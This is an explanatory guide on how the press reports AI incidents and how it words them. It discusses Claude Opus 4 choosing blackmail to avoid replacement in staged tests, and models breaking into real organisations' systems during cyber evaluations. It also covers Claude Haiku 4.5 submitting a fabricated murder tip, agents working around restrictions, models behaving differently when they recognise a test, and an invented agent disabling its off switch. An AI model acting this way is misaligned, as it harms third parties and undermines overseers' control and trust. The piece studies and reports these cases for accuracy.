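| OpenAI research model, September 2026 | Training run | The model's access to the internet |
| Waymo cars in a freeway closure, 2026 | Commercial service | All of it |

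AI systems can have different degrees of autonomy. Someone who asks a chatbot to draft an email, then reads and sends it, controls every important step. An AI agent can plan the steps and wait for approval before each important one, or act first and leave a log for a person to read later. In some automated tests, nobody reads the log until something prompts them to. The same model can work in any of these ways, depending on how much the people who set it up want to approve. Reporters who write that an AI "acted on its own" should name the steps it chose, because people usually set the goal, tools and limits.

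### The drone test that never took place

Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described a simulated test at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference held in London on May 23 and 24, 2023, according to PolitiFact. An AI-enabled drone had to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites, with a human giving the final order. In Hamilton's account, the drone "killed" its operator, who was getting in the way of its objective.

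The society included the story in a conference summary on its website, and a screenshot spread on social media. News reports of the talk appeared on June 1. The next day, according to Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators*, the society added a notice that Hamilton had misspoken and that the "simulation" was a hypothetical thought experiment from outside the military. South China Morning Post's *US colonel backtracks on claim that AI drone killed human operator* focused on the correction, so its readers could at least learn what had changed.

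The Air Force also complained that outlets had taken the remarks "out of context", according to Silicon UK's *US Air Force Denies Simulated AI Drone ‘Attacked’ Operator*. That was unfair to reporters who had copied the society's summary correctly, because the mistake was Hamilton's. Their source was a named officer whose job was testing AI, and a respectable institution had published his account, but they had no date, place or test report. Asking for any of these would probably have ended the story.

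Hamilton added that the Air Force had never run the experiment and wouldn't need to run it to see that the outcome was plausible. He may be right. Researchers worry about machines that pursue a target so literally that they treat a human veto as an obstacle. Newspapers could have reported his example as an argument for that worry, but outlets presented it as a test result, which implied experimental evidence that didn't exist.

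### Claude Opus 4 and the fictional engineer

Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic's researchers had the model act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it access to emails. These implied that the company would soon replace it with another AI system, and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an extramarital affair. The researchers also told the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. Claude Opus 4 often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), the safety report that accompanied the model.

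The best-known figure from the test is 84%, the share of runs in which the model resorted to blackmail when the emails described its replacement as more capable and sharing its values. The rate was higher when the emails implied that the replacement had different values.

The researchers had designed the scenario so that the model could only blackmail the engineer or accept being replaced. They also found that it strongly preferred to argue for its survival by ethical means, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers. A reporter can give the essentials in one sentence: in a fictional scenario with no other way to avoid replacement, the model chose blackmail in 84% of runs.

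Headlines about this work tend to leave out that the scenarios were fictional. Blockport's *Anthropic: Claude stopped blackmailing engineers after retraining* suggests that Claude had been blackmailing real engineers, though the article refers to simulated tests. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* attributes the explanation to the company but doesn't mention a test.

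Some reports also change the number. The Jerusalem Post wrote that blackmail and other misconduct occurred in "as many as 96% of tested scenarios" before the model's release, a figure that appears to come from a follow-up study by Anthropic. Both 84% and 96% are shares of repeated runs of a scenario, but "96% of tested scenarios" suggests that the model misbehaved in nearly every situation the researchers tried.

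A headline can also give a percentage without the test conditions. IBTimes UK reported in the full headline of *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* that an AI "Was Hiding Dangerous Intent 70% of the Time". The model was experimental, and Anthropic had trained it for a study, but a reader of the headline could easily take it for a product that deceives its users most of the time.

Reporters also need to know which version of a model the researchers tested. Apollo Research, an outside organization that tests models for deception, examined an early version of Claude Opus 4 and advised against deploying it, even inside Anthropic. Anthropic replied in the system card that this version was far too willing to follow harmful instructions, and that in most of Apollo's tests it was told to pursue some goal "at any cost". Anthropic believed that the finished model behaved roughly like other released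 models, but had no results for it on Apollo's tests. An accurate story would say that Apollo advised against releasing an early version of Claude Opus 4, and that Anthropic believes it fixed the problem.

### A rate from a test built to provoke

The chance that a model will blackmail somebody in ordinary use depends on two quantities:

chance of blackmail = chance that a provoking situation arises × chance that the model resorts to blackmail in it

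Anthropic's test measured only how often a model chose blackmail once it was in one kind of situation. Suppose that one in a million agent tasks put a model in that situation, and that it then chose blackmail 84% of the time. In 100 million tasks, 84 people would receive a threat. Each user's risk would be tiny, but the threats would still cause a scandal. The one-in-a-million rate and the number of tasks are invented, but they show how the 84% figure can be useless for predicting what will happen to a reader and still be a reason for the company to worry.

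Car makers crash cars into walls for a similar reason. Engineers use the tests to learn what happens to passengers in a crash, not to estimate how many drivers will crash. Anthropic has made a related argument for its newer staged tests, that a concrete example of an agent altering records or hiding a change to code lets other developers measure the same failure and build safeguards against it. In its follow-up to the blackmail test, Anthropic reported no evidence of such behavior in real deployments, but advised caution about giving models access to sensitive information in jobs with little human oversight.

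A report of "no evidence" also needs to include the number of runs checked. If a monitor checks *n* independent runs and finds no cases, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*. (At that rate, a search of *n* runs would find nothing about one time in twenty.) Finding nothing in a million runs is therefore consistent with three cases per million, and readers can learn very little from a search of only a hundred runs that finds nothing. It also matters whether the monitor would have recognized a case.

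Staged tests can also make a model look safer than it is. In Anthropic's follow-up, the model misbehaved less when it stated that it was in a test and more when it stated that the situation was real. The system card for a later model, Claude Haiku 4.5, didn't report full results for the blackmail scenarios. The model had repeatedly remarked that it was being tested, so Anthropic didn't trust the results to represent what it would do in a real emergency, according to a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. Blockport reports that the models after Haiku 4.5 didn't resort to blackmail in these tests. That is good news, but a reporter should ask how often those models recognized the test.

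*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, hugobowne's notes on a system card, gives two rates for Claude Mythos Preview close together. When researchers had written the beginning of the model's response, the model went on to do something destructive 18 to 25% of the time. In Anthropic's monitoring, it got around a restriction in fewer than 0.01% of completions (single responses). The rates measure different behaviors, so dividing one by the other would be meaningless.

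The monitored figure may also understate the risk in practice, because an agent can produce hundreds of completions in one task. If each of 200 completions had an independent 0.01% chance of getting around a restriction, the chance of at least one doing so would be 1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰, or about 2%.

### Tests that reached real systems

In 2026 some tests affected uninvolved organizations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises in which a model had to break into a simulated network and retrieve hidden data. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment, the models did have access, and they broke into the real systems of three organizations. In the worst case, a model reached a database with several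 hundred rows of a company's data. In another case, a model published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. The headline of Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) includes both important facts, that the systems were real and that the incidents happened during a test.

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* states that "the cause was not a model deciding to break out". That is correct about how the models got online, but it doesn't address what they did as evidence mounted that their targets were real. Judging by their written reasoning, Claude Opus 4.7 recognized in all four of its runs that the system was real, and continued. Claude Mythos 5 considered the possibility and wrongly rejected it. A third, unreleased model concluded that its target was real and stopped.

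In July Anthropic described these events as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, meaning the match between a model's behavior and what its makers intend. In September it reported that its researchers had since edited one of the transcripts to make it clearer that Mythos 5 was not in a simulation, and that the model still attacked. It now called the actions misaligned, though narrow in scope and unlikely in ordinary use. Reporters who had published the July explanation had good reason to revisit it.

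The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately turned on internet access for one test, so the results are harder to blame on an accidental connection. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise's intended scope in ways that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

The institute's rate was 21% (nine of 43 runs), while Anthropic's July review found six such runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. The institute's rate is nearly 5,000 times higher, though Mythos 5 was among the models in both sets. Most of the gap probably comes from what each organization counted. Anthropic's total included many exercises in which the model could have obtained internet access, and the company didn't say how many gave it a working connection. The institute deliberately gave its model a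 connection. Its sample was also small, so the true rate for that test could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 35%. Either rate would make an accurate headline, but neither measures how often Claude attacks strangers in ordinary use.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

On October 9, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed more incidents, some involving websites of US federal, state and local agencies. In one, a model ran its own commands on a university's server after failing to reach a tool it needed. In another, a model took data from a state agency without paying the required fee. Anthropic attributed most of the behavior to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it should stop.

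The case that made the headlines began when Anthropic set Claude Haiku 4.5 to inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected webpages. One page described an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a form for tips. The model wrote, "I may have information regarding this case," and said it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page, although the page did not describe a suspect. It left the name and contact fields blank and submitted the form, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) recounts.

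People had chosen the exercise and set the rules, which prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms. The model chose the task and wrote the text, and no person approved it before submission. Anthropic believed the model was only producing example content and did not intend to mislead anyone. The model's intent affects whether verbs such as "lied" are fair, but a detective who followed up the tip would have lost the same amount of time either way.

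The website that received the false tip from Anthropic's Claude marked it as spam and never forwarded it to police, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), an Associated Press story. Anthropic described the real-world impact of all the cases it had found so far as minimal. The police department thought fabricated evidence in a murder case was no less serious when it caused no damage. These judgments are compatible because Anthropic was describing what happened, while the police were also concerned with what could have happened.

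Several outlets did not separate the time Anthropic took to find the false tip from the time it took to report it. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) reports that the model submitted the tip on July 18, Anthropic found it on September 28, and the police learned of it on October 7. (Anthropic gave the last date as October 8.) The company therefore took 72 days to notice the tip and another nine to tell the police. The department called the delay "in detecting and reporting" the tip unacceptable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) shortened this to criticism of the company "for taking two months to report the incident". A reader would conclude that Anthropic had known about the tip for two months without reporting it, when the larger failure was that nobody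 had been watching during the first 72 days.

Landymore (2026), in *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip*, led with the department's anger. The Business Times took a broader view in *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites* (2026). The tip deserved attention because anyone can understand it, but a security specialist would probably worry more about the university server. Fortune and Bot Mutiny left out how many webpages the model had worked through. Readers needed that number to judge whether the fault was common, as one false tip in a hundred pages would suggest, or rare, as one in ten million would.

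### OpenAI's pause

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described what had changed since. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and the company's strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI also requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release.

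The headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) also included the claim that the company's "kill switch failed". "Escaped containment" and "gained limited internet access" can both describe a model getting out of a restricted environment and onto the internet, but the first makes the event sound more serious. Readers can't learn from either phrase whether the model affected anyone else's systems, which they would need to know before comparing the event with the Hugging Face break-in. The kill switch claim needed a few sentences explaining what should have stopped the model and how long it kept running. Reporters could have asked OpenAI the same question in November, when it announced the 35-second figure.

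An 11-day halt to a company's most important training is expensive, so it is fairly good evidence that OpenAI took the event seriously. It is weaker evidence of how dangerous the model was, since a company might also stop because it doesn't know what happened or wants to reassure regulators after a bad summer. OpenAI had announced a separate two-week halt to some of its training on August 18, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). Reporters who mention "the pause" should therefore give its dates.

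People disagree about what such events reveal. Many security experts said that basic controls would have prevented a lot of them, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). On that view, the companies were careless. Others, including Anthropic's chief executive, feared that the Hugging Face break-in was only the beginning. Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, told Axios that both weak controls and faster-than-expected progress were to blame. These two causes are related, because a control that was adequate for last year's model may not contain this year's.

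### Counting crashes against miles

Driverless cars provide the best example of a denominator because they operate in public and their mileage is recorded. On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had driven into a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo, which says there were no injuries or collisions, then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. By the end of the month, it had also issued two safety recalls, one for a fault it could not yet fix, as Carscoops reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

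Waymo's cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, according to *Fortune*'s *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). A reader who saw only the stories above would assume that the cars were more dangerous than human drivers.

Suppose Waymo's cars had 180 injury crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have had 1,000. The headlines "Driverless cars involved in 180 injury crashes" and "Driverless cars avoid 820 injury crashes" would both be true. To use either one fairly, an editor has to print the number of miles driven and the comparison with human drivers.

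The 82% figure comes from Waymo's own analysis, and the company has an interest in the result. Researchers can count a fleet's crashes, but they have to estimate how many comparable human drivers would have had, and that estimate depends on how well they match the roads, cities and conditions. The period studied also ended before the November events. An average over hundreds of millions of miles can hide a particular weakness, such as freeway construction zones, and a count of injury crashes leaves out incidents like driving around a police car. The freeway suspension and the 82% figure can both be justified, because California was responding to a specific fault and Waymo was describing an overall record.

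No company has published anything as clear for AI agents. There is no agreed unit like the mile, since an agent's task can take ten seconds or two days. There is also no human baseline like the one for drivers. Employees submit false forms and get around restrictions too, but nobody knows how often.

### Who finds out, and when

The public usually learns about incidents inside AI companies from the companies themselves. Two of the three organizations in Anthropic's July report had not noticed the break-ins, and Anthropic had not managed to reach the third. The Philadelphia police had not noticed the tip. Anthropic began searching its records only after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in.

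Some incidents became public only months after they happened.

| Incident | When it happened | When it became public |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models upload files to public sites without asking the user | October 2025 and January 2026 | September 16, 2026 |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into a real system during a test | January 2026 | September 9, 2026 |
| Google's Gemini gets into three companies' websites during a test | May 2026 | By September 19, 2026 |
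| Claude Haiku 4.5 submits the false tip | July 18, 2026 | October 9, 2026 |

The companies themselves disclosed three of these. Google revealed the Gemini incident only after *The Wall Street Journal* approached it, according to a Verge report that Bot Mutiny cites, and said that the model had stopped each time. Outsiders can also be the first to publish, as the UK institute was with its own report on Mythos 5 in August.

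Chen told Axios that the industry has no shared framework for what to disclose. OpenAI aims to disclose incidents within six business days if they are ready to publish and within 12 if they need a minor investigation. Complex cases involving third parties, which are usually the ones outsiders most want to hear about, will take longer. Conrad Stosz of the AI oversight lab Transluce welcomed Anthropic's October disclosure but said it showed the need for independent verification.

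Even a company that searches in good faith can miss incidents. Anthropic's first scan missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth break-in, which staff found while assembling material for METR, the outside evaluator. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe, a result it announced on September 9, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The false tip, which Anthropic considers much less severe, came to light 19 days later. The reported total of four incidents therefore depended on how Anthropic had searched and how severe an incident had to be to count.

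Companies also differ in how they group events into incidents. Anthropic's three incidents in July took place in six runs. One of OpenAI's six September incidents consisted of 27 pieces of text in which a model had inserted instructions to ignore its developers. Another covered two uploads three months apart. A chart showing six incidents for OpenAI and three for Anthropic would compare how the two companies group events.

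A company that searches its records for incidents and publishes the results also gets bad headlines that companies avoid by never looking. Reporters can reduce this unfairness by asking companies that haven't published results whether they have searched, how many records they covered, and what they found.

### What incident databases can count

Reporters who want to show that incidents are increasing often use a public database. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from the public, mostly news articles, and its editors group reports of the same event under one entry. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses software to find and sort news stories about incidents and hazards.

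These collections are good for finding examples. A reporter writing about false arrests can see whether the same kind of tool has failed before, in which cities, and what its maker said at the time. The collections can also show that something has happened at least once, which is sometimes enough for a story.

Incident databases compiled from news reports can't show how often AI systems fail, because nobody knows how many times the systems worked without trouble. The trend in entries is also unreliable, because it depends on both how many incidents happen and what share the press covers. If 500 incidents occur one year and the press covers 10% of them, a database gains 50 entries. If 400 occur the next year and the press covers 20%, it gains 80. Recorded incidents would then rise by 60% while actual incidents fell by 20%. AI received far more coverage in 2026 than it did five years earlier,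 so part of any rise in entries over that period will reflect the added coverage.

Not every entry describes harm, either. The OECD's *Anthropic Finds Claude AI Can Engage in Deceptive and Harmful Behaviors* (2026) describes a laboratory study in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 resorted to blackmail and cheating in high-pressure simulations. According to the entry's AI-written summary, no real-world harm occurred. It is reasonable to include such a study in a hazard monitor, but a reporter who counts every entry as an "incident" mixes simulated blackmail with real injuries.

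A list drawn from company documents has a different bias. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 cases from public sources, 21 from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. Ranking companies by these cases would make Anthropic's models look seven times as troublesome as OpenAI's, and all other companies' models look free of problems. The list mostly reflects which companies describe their models' misbehavior in enough detail for METR to use. METR doesn't present it as a count of incidents, and METR chose its own examples of cheating because they were interesting.

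The false tip shows that such lists can miss incidents. A spam filter caught it and the police never saw it, so there would have been no news story to collect if Anthropic hadn't checked its own logs.

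## Words and pictures that give machines intentions

In autumn 2024 the historian Yuval Noah Harari told viewers of the talk show *Morning Joe* what OpenAI's GPT-4 did when it couldn't solve a captcha, a visual puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. "What it did was access an online webpage where you can hire humans," he said. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) opens with his version and argues that stories about machines with a will of their own reveal more about people than about language models. *Exploring Supervised Approaches to the Detection of Anthropomorphic Language* (Shardlow, Williams and colleagues, 2025) quotes a news sentence which adds that the system "lied" when a human asked if it was a robot, claiming to be a person with a visual impairment.

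Each verb here is a separate claim. "Access" is accurate only if the model operated the website itself, rather than a researcher doing so for it. "Lied" means that the model made a false statement in order to deceive, and a reporter would need evidence of that intent beyond the statement itself, such as the model's written reasoning.

Other common verbs have the same problem. "Refuses" can describe a model that declines a request, a filter that blocks the request before the model receives it, or an agent that keeps running after an order to stop. "Escapes" suggests a barrier and an effort to get past it, but in Anthropic's cybersecurity exercises the internet connection was already open by mistake. "Wants" suggests a lasting preference that would appear in other situations, which a single transcript can't establish.

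### Putting a number on it

Cheng, Gligorić and colleagues (2024), in *AnthroScore*, found a way to measure human-like wording without a list of forbidden words. They relied on the fact that English speakers use "he" and "she" for people and "it" for things. For the sentence "The system refused to answer", the method works like this:

1. Remove the name of the system, leaving a blank before "refused to answer".
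2. Ask a language model trained to fill in missing words how likely each word is in the blank.
3. Add up the probabilities of "he", "she", "him" and "her", then do the same for "it" and "its".
4. Divide the first total by the second and take the natural logarithm.

Suppose the human pronouns have a total probability of 0.6 and the non-human ones 0.3, with other words sharing the remaining 0.1. The score is ln(0.6 ÷ 0.3) = ln 2, or about 0.69. Swapping the two totals would give −0.69, and equal totals would give 0. The logarithm puts "twice as likely to be human" and "half as likely" at the same distance from zero. A text's score is the average over all sentences that mention the system.

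Cheng and her co-authors applied this measure to the abstracts of 601,964 papers in computer science and statistics, and to the headlines and opening lines of 13,719 news stories that cited such papers. The news text scored higher than the abstracts overall and in each of the ten largest research fields. But journalists who describe machines in human terms are often following the scientists. The abstracts' scores rose between 2007 and 2023, while the news text showed no significant trend. *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2025) used a modified version of the measure and found that the share of abstracts with at least one sentence scoring above zero rose from 34% in January 2023 to 40% in December 2024.

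News may describe machines as people more than research does partly because of how the sentences are phrased. Researchers often write "we propose a model", which treats the model as something people make. The verbs most typical of news sentences that scored high for humanizing machines were "say", "hire", "beat", "encounter" and "fool".

AnthroScore also has the weakness that it can give a high score to a sentence denying that a machine thinks, because it measures whether the sentence sounds like one about a person. One of the paper's high-scoring examples says that large language models "don't actually think", and one of its low-scoring examples credits DeepMind with models that can mimic human cognition.

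Human coders therefore provide a useful check. Shardlow and colleagues had people label every claim in 49 news articles about AI from the BBC, *The New York Times* and The Register, published in May and June 2023. They found explicitly human-like wording, such as "understands" or "knows", in 7.3% of the claims. Another 17.2% used ambiguous words such as "learned", which specialists read as technical terms but other people may not. Yet 43 of the 49 articles (88%) contained at least one claim of either kind. A single "learned" is enough to put an article in that group, so the 88% figure is a poor measure of how misleading the coverage was. When the same team compared AnthroScore with its coders' judgments of research abstracts, the correlation was only 0.19, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

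*Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media* (Nguyen and Wischnewski, 2026), the largest count of news coverage, examined 1,631 articles about language models published by 15 outlets between 2022 and 2024. It found that 45.5% presented the technology as doing things, but only 8.8% presented it as having a mind, and it found none that gave it feelings. Some writers used mental language to attack the products, for example by calling chatbots "bullshitters".

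### The chatbots that "invented a language"

In 2017 researchers at Facebook and Georgia Tech trained chatbots to negotiate with each other over books, hats and balls. The training did not reward the bots for sticking to English, and they drifted into a shorthand. According to Fortune (2026), a line such as "i i can i i i everything else" meant "I'll have three, and you have everything else."

The *Telegraph* reported that Facebook "shuts down robots after they invent their own language". Other headlines collected in The Logical Indian's *Did Facebook Shut Down A "Creepy AI" For Inventing Its Own Language?* (2017) said that engineers "panic, pull plug", and the articles came with pictures of ominous robots, though the experiment involved no robots. The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017) complained that same week that *The Sun* had asked whether machines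 were taking over and that Australia's Seven News had spoken of an "artificial intelligence emergency".

The worst errors in these stories were about the people. "Invent their own language" is a defensible, if loose, description of what the bots did, but the claim that the researchers panicked was false, and it gave readers a reason to be afraid. Mike Lewis, one of the researchers, had already said that they ended the chats because "our interest was having bots who could talk to people". The Independent quoted him and told readers that nobody had panicked. According to *How The Story Of Facebook "Shutting" Its AI* (Sneha, 2017), Dhruv Batra, another Facebook researcher, explained that the team had reprogrammed the bots to use English rather than shutting them down.

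The Independent also mentioned that the bots learned to feign interest in an item so that they could later appear to sacrifice it. "Feign" implies intention, and it is hard to describe the tactic briefly without a word that does. A reader worried about AI had more to learn from this tactic than from the garbled English, but the headlines were about the secret language.

### The case against intentional words

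Critics of such language worry most about who gets the blame. In 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, produced posts praising Hitler. NBC News ran the headline "AI chatbot Grok issues apology for antisemitic posts", which made the chatbot the subject and left out both xAI and Musk. Parker Molloy objected in *Stop Pretending Chatbots Have Feelings* that xAI, not Grok, had issued the statement.

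A later case was worse because xAI had made no statement at all. A user asked Grok to generate a "heartfelt apology" for images it had produced, and outlets reported the output as though xAI had responded. Tech Policy Press' *Anthropomorphism is breaking our ability to judge AI* notes that Grok couldn't have investigated how the images came about, so its explanation had no value as news. The human-like wording led reporters to treat generated text as a source. *Agents Without Agency* (Timaite and Castelle, 2025) argues that companies may have an incentive to persuade the public that their models are "agentic", since this moves responsibility from the developer to an opaque machine.

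A second objection is that using one intentional word for a machine makes others seem to apply. The philosopher Maarten Boudry argues in *What Does AI Want?* that once people accept that an AI system has "goals", they easily assume that it is also selfish and hungry for power. As an essay published by Human Progress notes, every goal-directed agent people knew until recently was a product of natural selection, so people expect goals and self-preservation to come together. A chess program "wants" to checkmate its opponent in a loose sense, but nobody expects it to resist being switched off.

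### The case for them

The chess program is also the standard example in defense of describing machines as having intentions. Philosophers say that someone takes the "intentional stance" when they predict what a thing will do by treating it as an agent with beliefs and goals. A player who assumes that the program wants to win can anticipate many of its moves, whereas a complete description of its circuits would be useless during a game. The assumption is justified because it predicts well, whether or not the program experiences anything.

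Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares rely on this kind of reasoning in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. As Lance Fortnow summarizes it in Computational Complexity's *Computers Don't Want* (2025), they accept that AI has no wants of its own but think people can reason about it as though it did. Fortnow questions that step. Yudkowsky and Soares don't accept every human comparison, though. In If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, they reject both the idea that AI systems will turn on humanity out of resentment at unpaid work and the assumption that a machine must behave in a "mechanical" way. They and Boudry agree that AI won't hold grudges. Their disagreement, which word choice can't settle, is about whether a system that pursues a target hard enough will protect itself because that helps it reach the target.

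Anthropic makes a more practical argument from experiments on its own model. Its 2026 research on "emotion concepts" found patterns inside Claude that correspond to emotions and affect what it does. For instance, weakening the link between failed software tests and desperation might make Claude less likely to write code that cheats. Anthropic says it may sometimes be "practically advisable" to reason as if Claude felt desperate, but doesn't claim that it does. A researcher who refused to use the word "desperate" might overlook a warning sign.

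Tech Policy Press' *Personifying AI harms people and protects companies* replies that a model's food-related patterns can become active without the model being hungry. It also accepts that the emotion patterns can help researchers steer a model and predict harmful actions. The two sides therefore agree on much of the evidence but disagree about whether a term that is useful in a laboratory is safe to use in public. Anthropic has an interest in the answer because it sells a chatbot with a human-like manner.

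In *Choosing our words carefully*, Tech Policy Press says it has tried to attribute agency to the people who build and use a technology and never to the technology itself. This strict rule would have prevented the Grok headlines, but it fails on the false tip in Philadelphia, because "Anthropic sent police a false murder tip" wrongly suggests that an employee wrote the tip. It also fails on the staged Claude Opus 4 test, where "blackmail" is the shortest accurate name for a threat with a condition attached, and removing the word would make the model's output harder to understand.

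The better arguments on each side are compatible. A goal verb is justified when a system keeps working toward the same result in different ways, for example by trying a second login after the first one fails. A reporter can use the verb and still name the company that built the system, gave it access and failed to watch it. Words for feelings require much stronger evidence, and most stories don't need them.

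### Whether the wording changes readers' judgments

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested the assumption behind much of this dispute, that human-like wording affects how the public sees AI. They gave American participants seven or eight pages about either language models or recommendation systems, in versions that differed only in how human-like the wording was. Where one version had "how they think and make the decisions they do", the other had "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, participants answered questions on topics such as blame for harm, loss of control, jobs and safety testing.

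With both technologies combined, 12 of the 13 measures favored the conclusion that the wording made no meaningful difference, and the other was inconclusive. For language models alone, seven measures favored no difference, one weakly favored an effect and five were inconclusive. A separate group who read articles about catastrophic dangers became more negative about AI's effect on society and less confident in safety testing, so a single sitting could change some opinions. The content of the articles seems to have mattered more than the verbs. The experiment, with 815 participants in the final sample, couldn't detect very small effects or those that build up over years of headlines.

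Wording may still affect whom readers blame for a particular accident. Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, had 122 students read about "Dr. A.I.", a chatbot whose dangerous home cure put people in the hospital. In one version the chatbot "made an error when it recommended" the cure, while the other version described the chatbot as a tool. Petersen and Almor report that readers of the first version held the company less responsible.

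The evidence for that finding is shaky. On a scale from 1 to 100, the company's average rating was 72 when the text presented the AI as an agent and 69 when it presented it as a tool, the opposite of the reported effect. The effect appears only in a statistical model that also accounts for the students' experience with AI. Petersen and Almor have a reason to prefer the model, because the ratings clustered at a few values and made the averages uninformative, but the result needs repeating with more people. *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* reported an earlier experiment, about making art rather than injuring patients, in which people assigned an AI system more responsibility for a picture when the text called it an artist instead of an artist's tool.

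Accuracy is therefore the main reason for careful wording. An editor should change "Grok apologizes" because Grok's output was not a company statement, even if the change would not affect any reader's opinion of AI.

### What the guides advise

The Associated Press tells its journalists to avoid language that gives AI systems human characteristics, not to use gendered pronouns for them, and to remember that the people who build them have their own biases and aims, according to Meir's *AI guidance, terms added to AP Stylebook*. The Associated Press's *AI* says the reason is that the systems lack thoughts and feelings but can seem to have them. Garance Burke, who worked on the guidance, told the Reuters Institute that the most common pitfall she saw was coverage that implied AI systems have thoughts and feelings.

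The 2026 edition of the AP Stylebook added an entry for "AI agent", which it describes as a system designed to act autonomously for a person or institution. It advises writers to explain what the agent is used for (Roush, 2026, *AP Stylebook expands artificial intelligence entry*). Reporters can describe an agent's actions without attributing feelings to it. For example, "the agent deleted the files" follows the stylebook's advice, but "the agent panicked and deleted the files" does not.

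Pictures can imply things about AI that a careful writer has avoided saying. Better Images of AI (2023), a nonprofit collaboration, advises against white robots, human brains, descending code, the color blue, science fiction references, white men in suits, and variations on Michelangelo's *The Creation of Adam*. A robot above a story about a chatbot suggests that the chatbot has a body. It also hides the developers, who are accountable for the technology. Its guide is based on a year of workshops and conversations with more than 100 experts, which are a good way to collect objections to these images but don't measure what readers conclude from them.

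Newsrooms use these pictures mostly because stock libraries offer little else, as an Oxford researcher explains in the Reuters Institute's *What's wrong with the robots?*. AIhub's *Playbook released with guidance on creating images of AI* (2025) describes one project's playbook for making new illustrations from archive material. Editors can often find a better picture in the story itself. The tip form from the Philadelphia website, or a photograph of the actual car in a Waymo story, would show readers part of the evidence.

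### One headline, three ways

Take an invented case. A lender's AI agent is working through loan files when an employee sends an order to stop. The agent edits the settings file that would have halted it and carries on for 40 minutes. A newspaper prints "Rogue AI refuses to die". To defend that headline, the writer would have to show that the agent understood the order as a kind of death and objected to it. Three alternatives commit the writer to less:

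- "Lender's AI ran for 40 minutes after order to stop." The writer needs only the times of the order and of the last action. But the headline would also fit a slow network connection, so it hides the most worrying fact, that the agent changed the file.
- "AI agent disabled its off switch to finish loan job." This includes the edit and adds a purpose. The log can establish the edit. To support the purpose, somebody would have to run the agent again with the job already finished and see whether it still changed the file.
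- "Lender let AI agent disable its own off switch." Now the subject is the company, and the writer has to show that the lender gave the agent permission to edit that file, or knew that it could and did nothing.

A writer who has only the log could use the headline "Lender's AI agent disabled its off switch and kept working". This headline names the owner and reports what the agent did, but leaves the reason open until someone has tested it.

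## The Anthropic resignation of September 2026 and the argument over its coverage

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and warned on X that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". Two days later his post had more than 150 million views. Journalists and media critics soon argued about whether the press had reported an important warning or spread a baseless panic. Nearly everything the main speakers said is public, so anyone can check the headlines against it and check the critics' claims against the headlines.

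### Seven posts

Coxon worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. He did this first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, which he considered more cautious, according to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026), an AFP story. He announced his departure in a thread of seven posts, writing in the first that neither company was "acting responsibly" and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence".

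In the sentence that outlets quoted most, Coxon wrote that "the people building AI earnestly believe" it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", a worry he plainly shared. "This is not a marketing stunt," he added. He also wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding phrases for the press but express fear in private.

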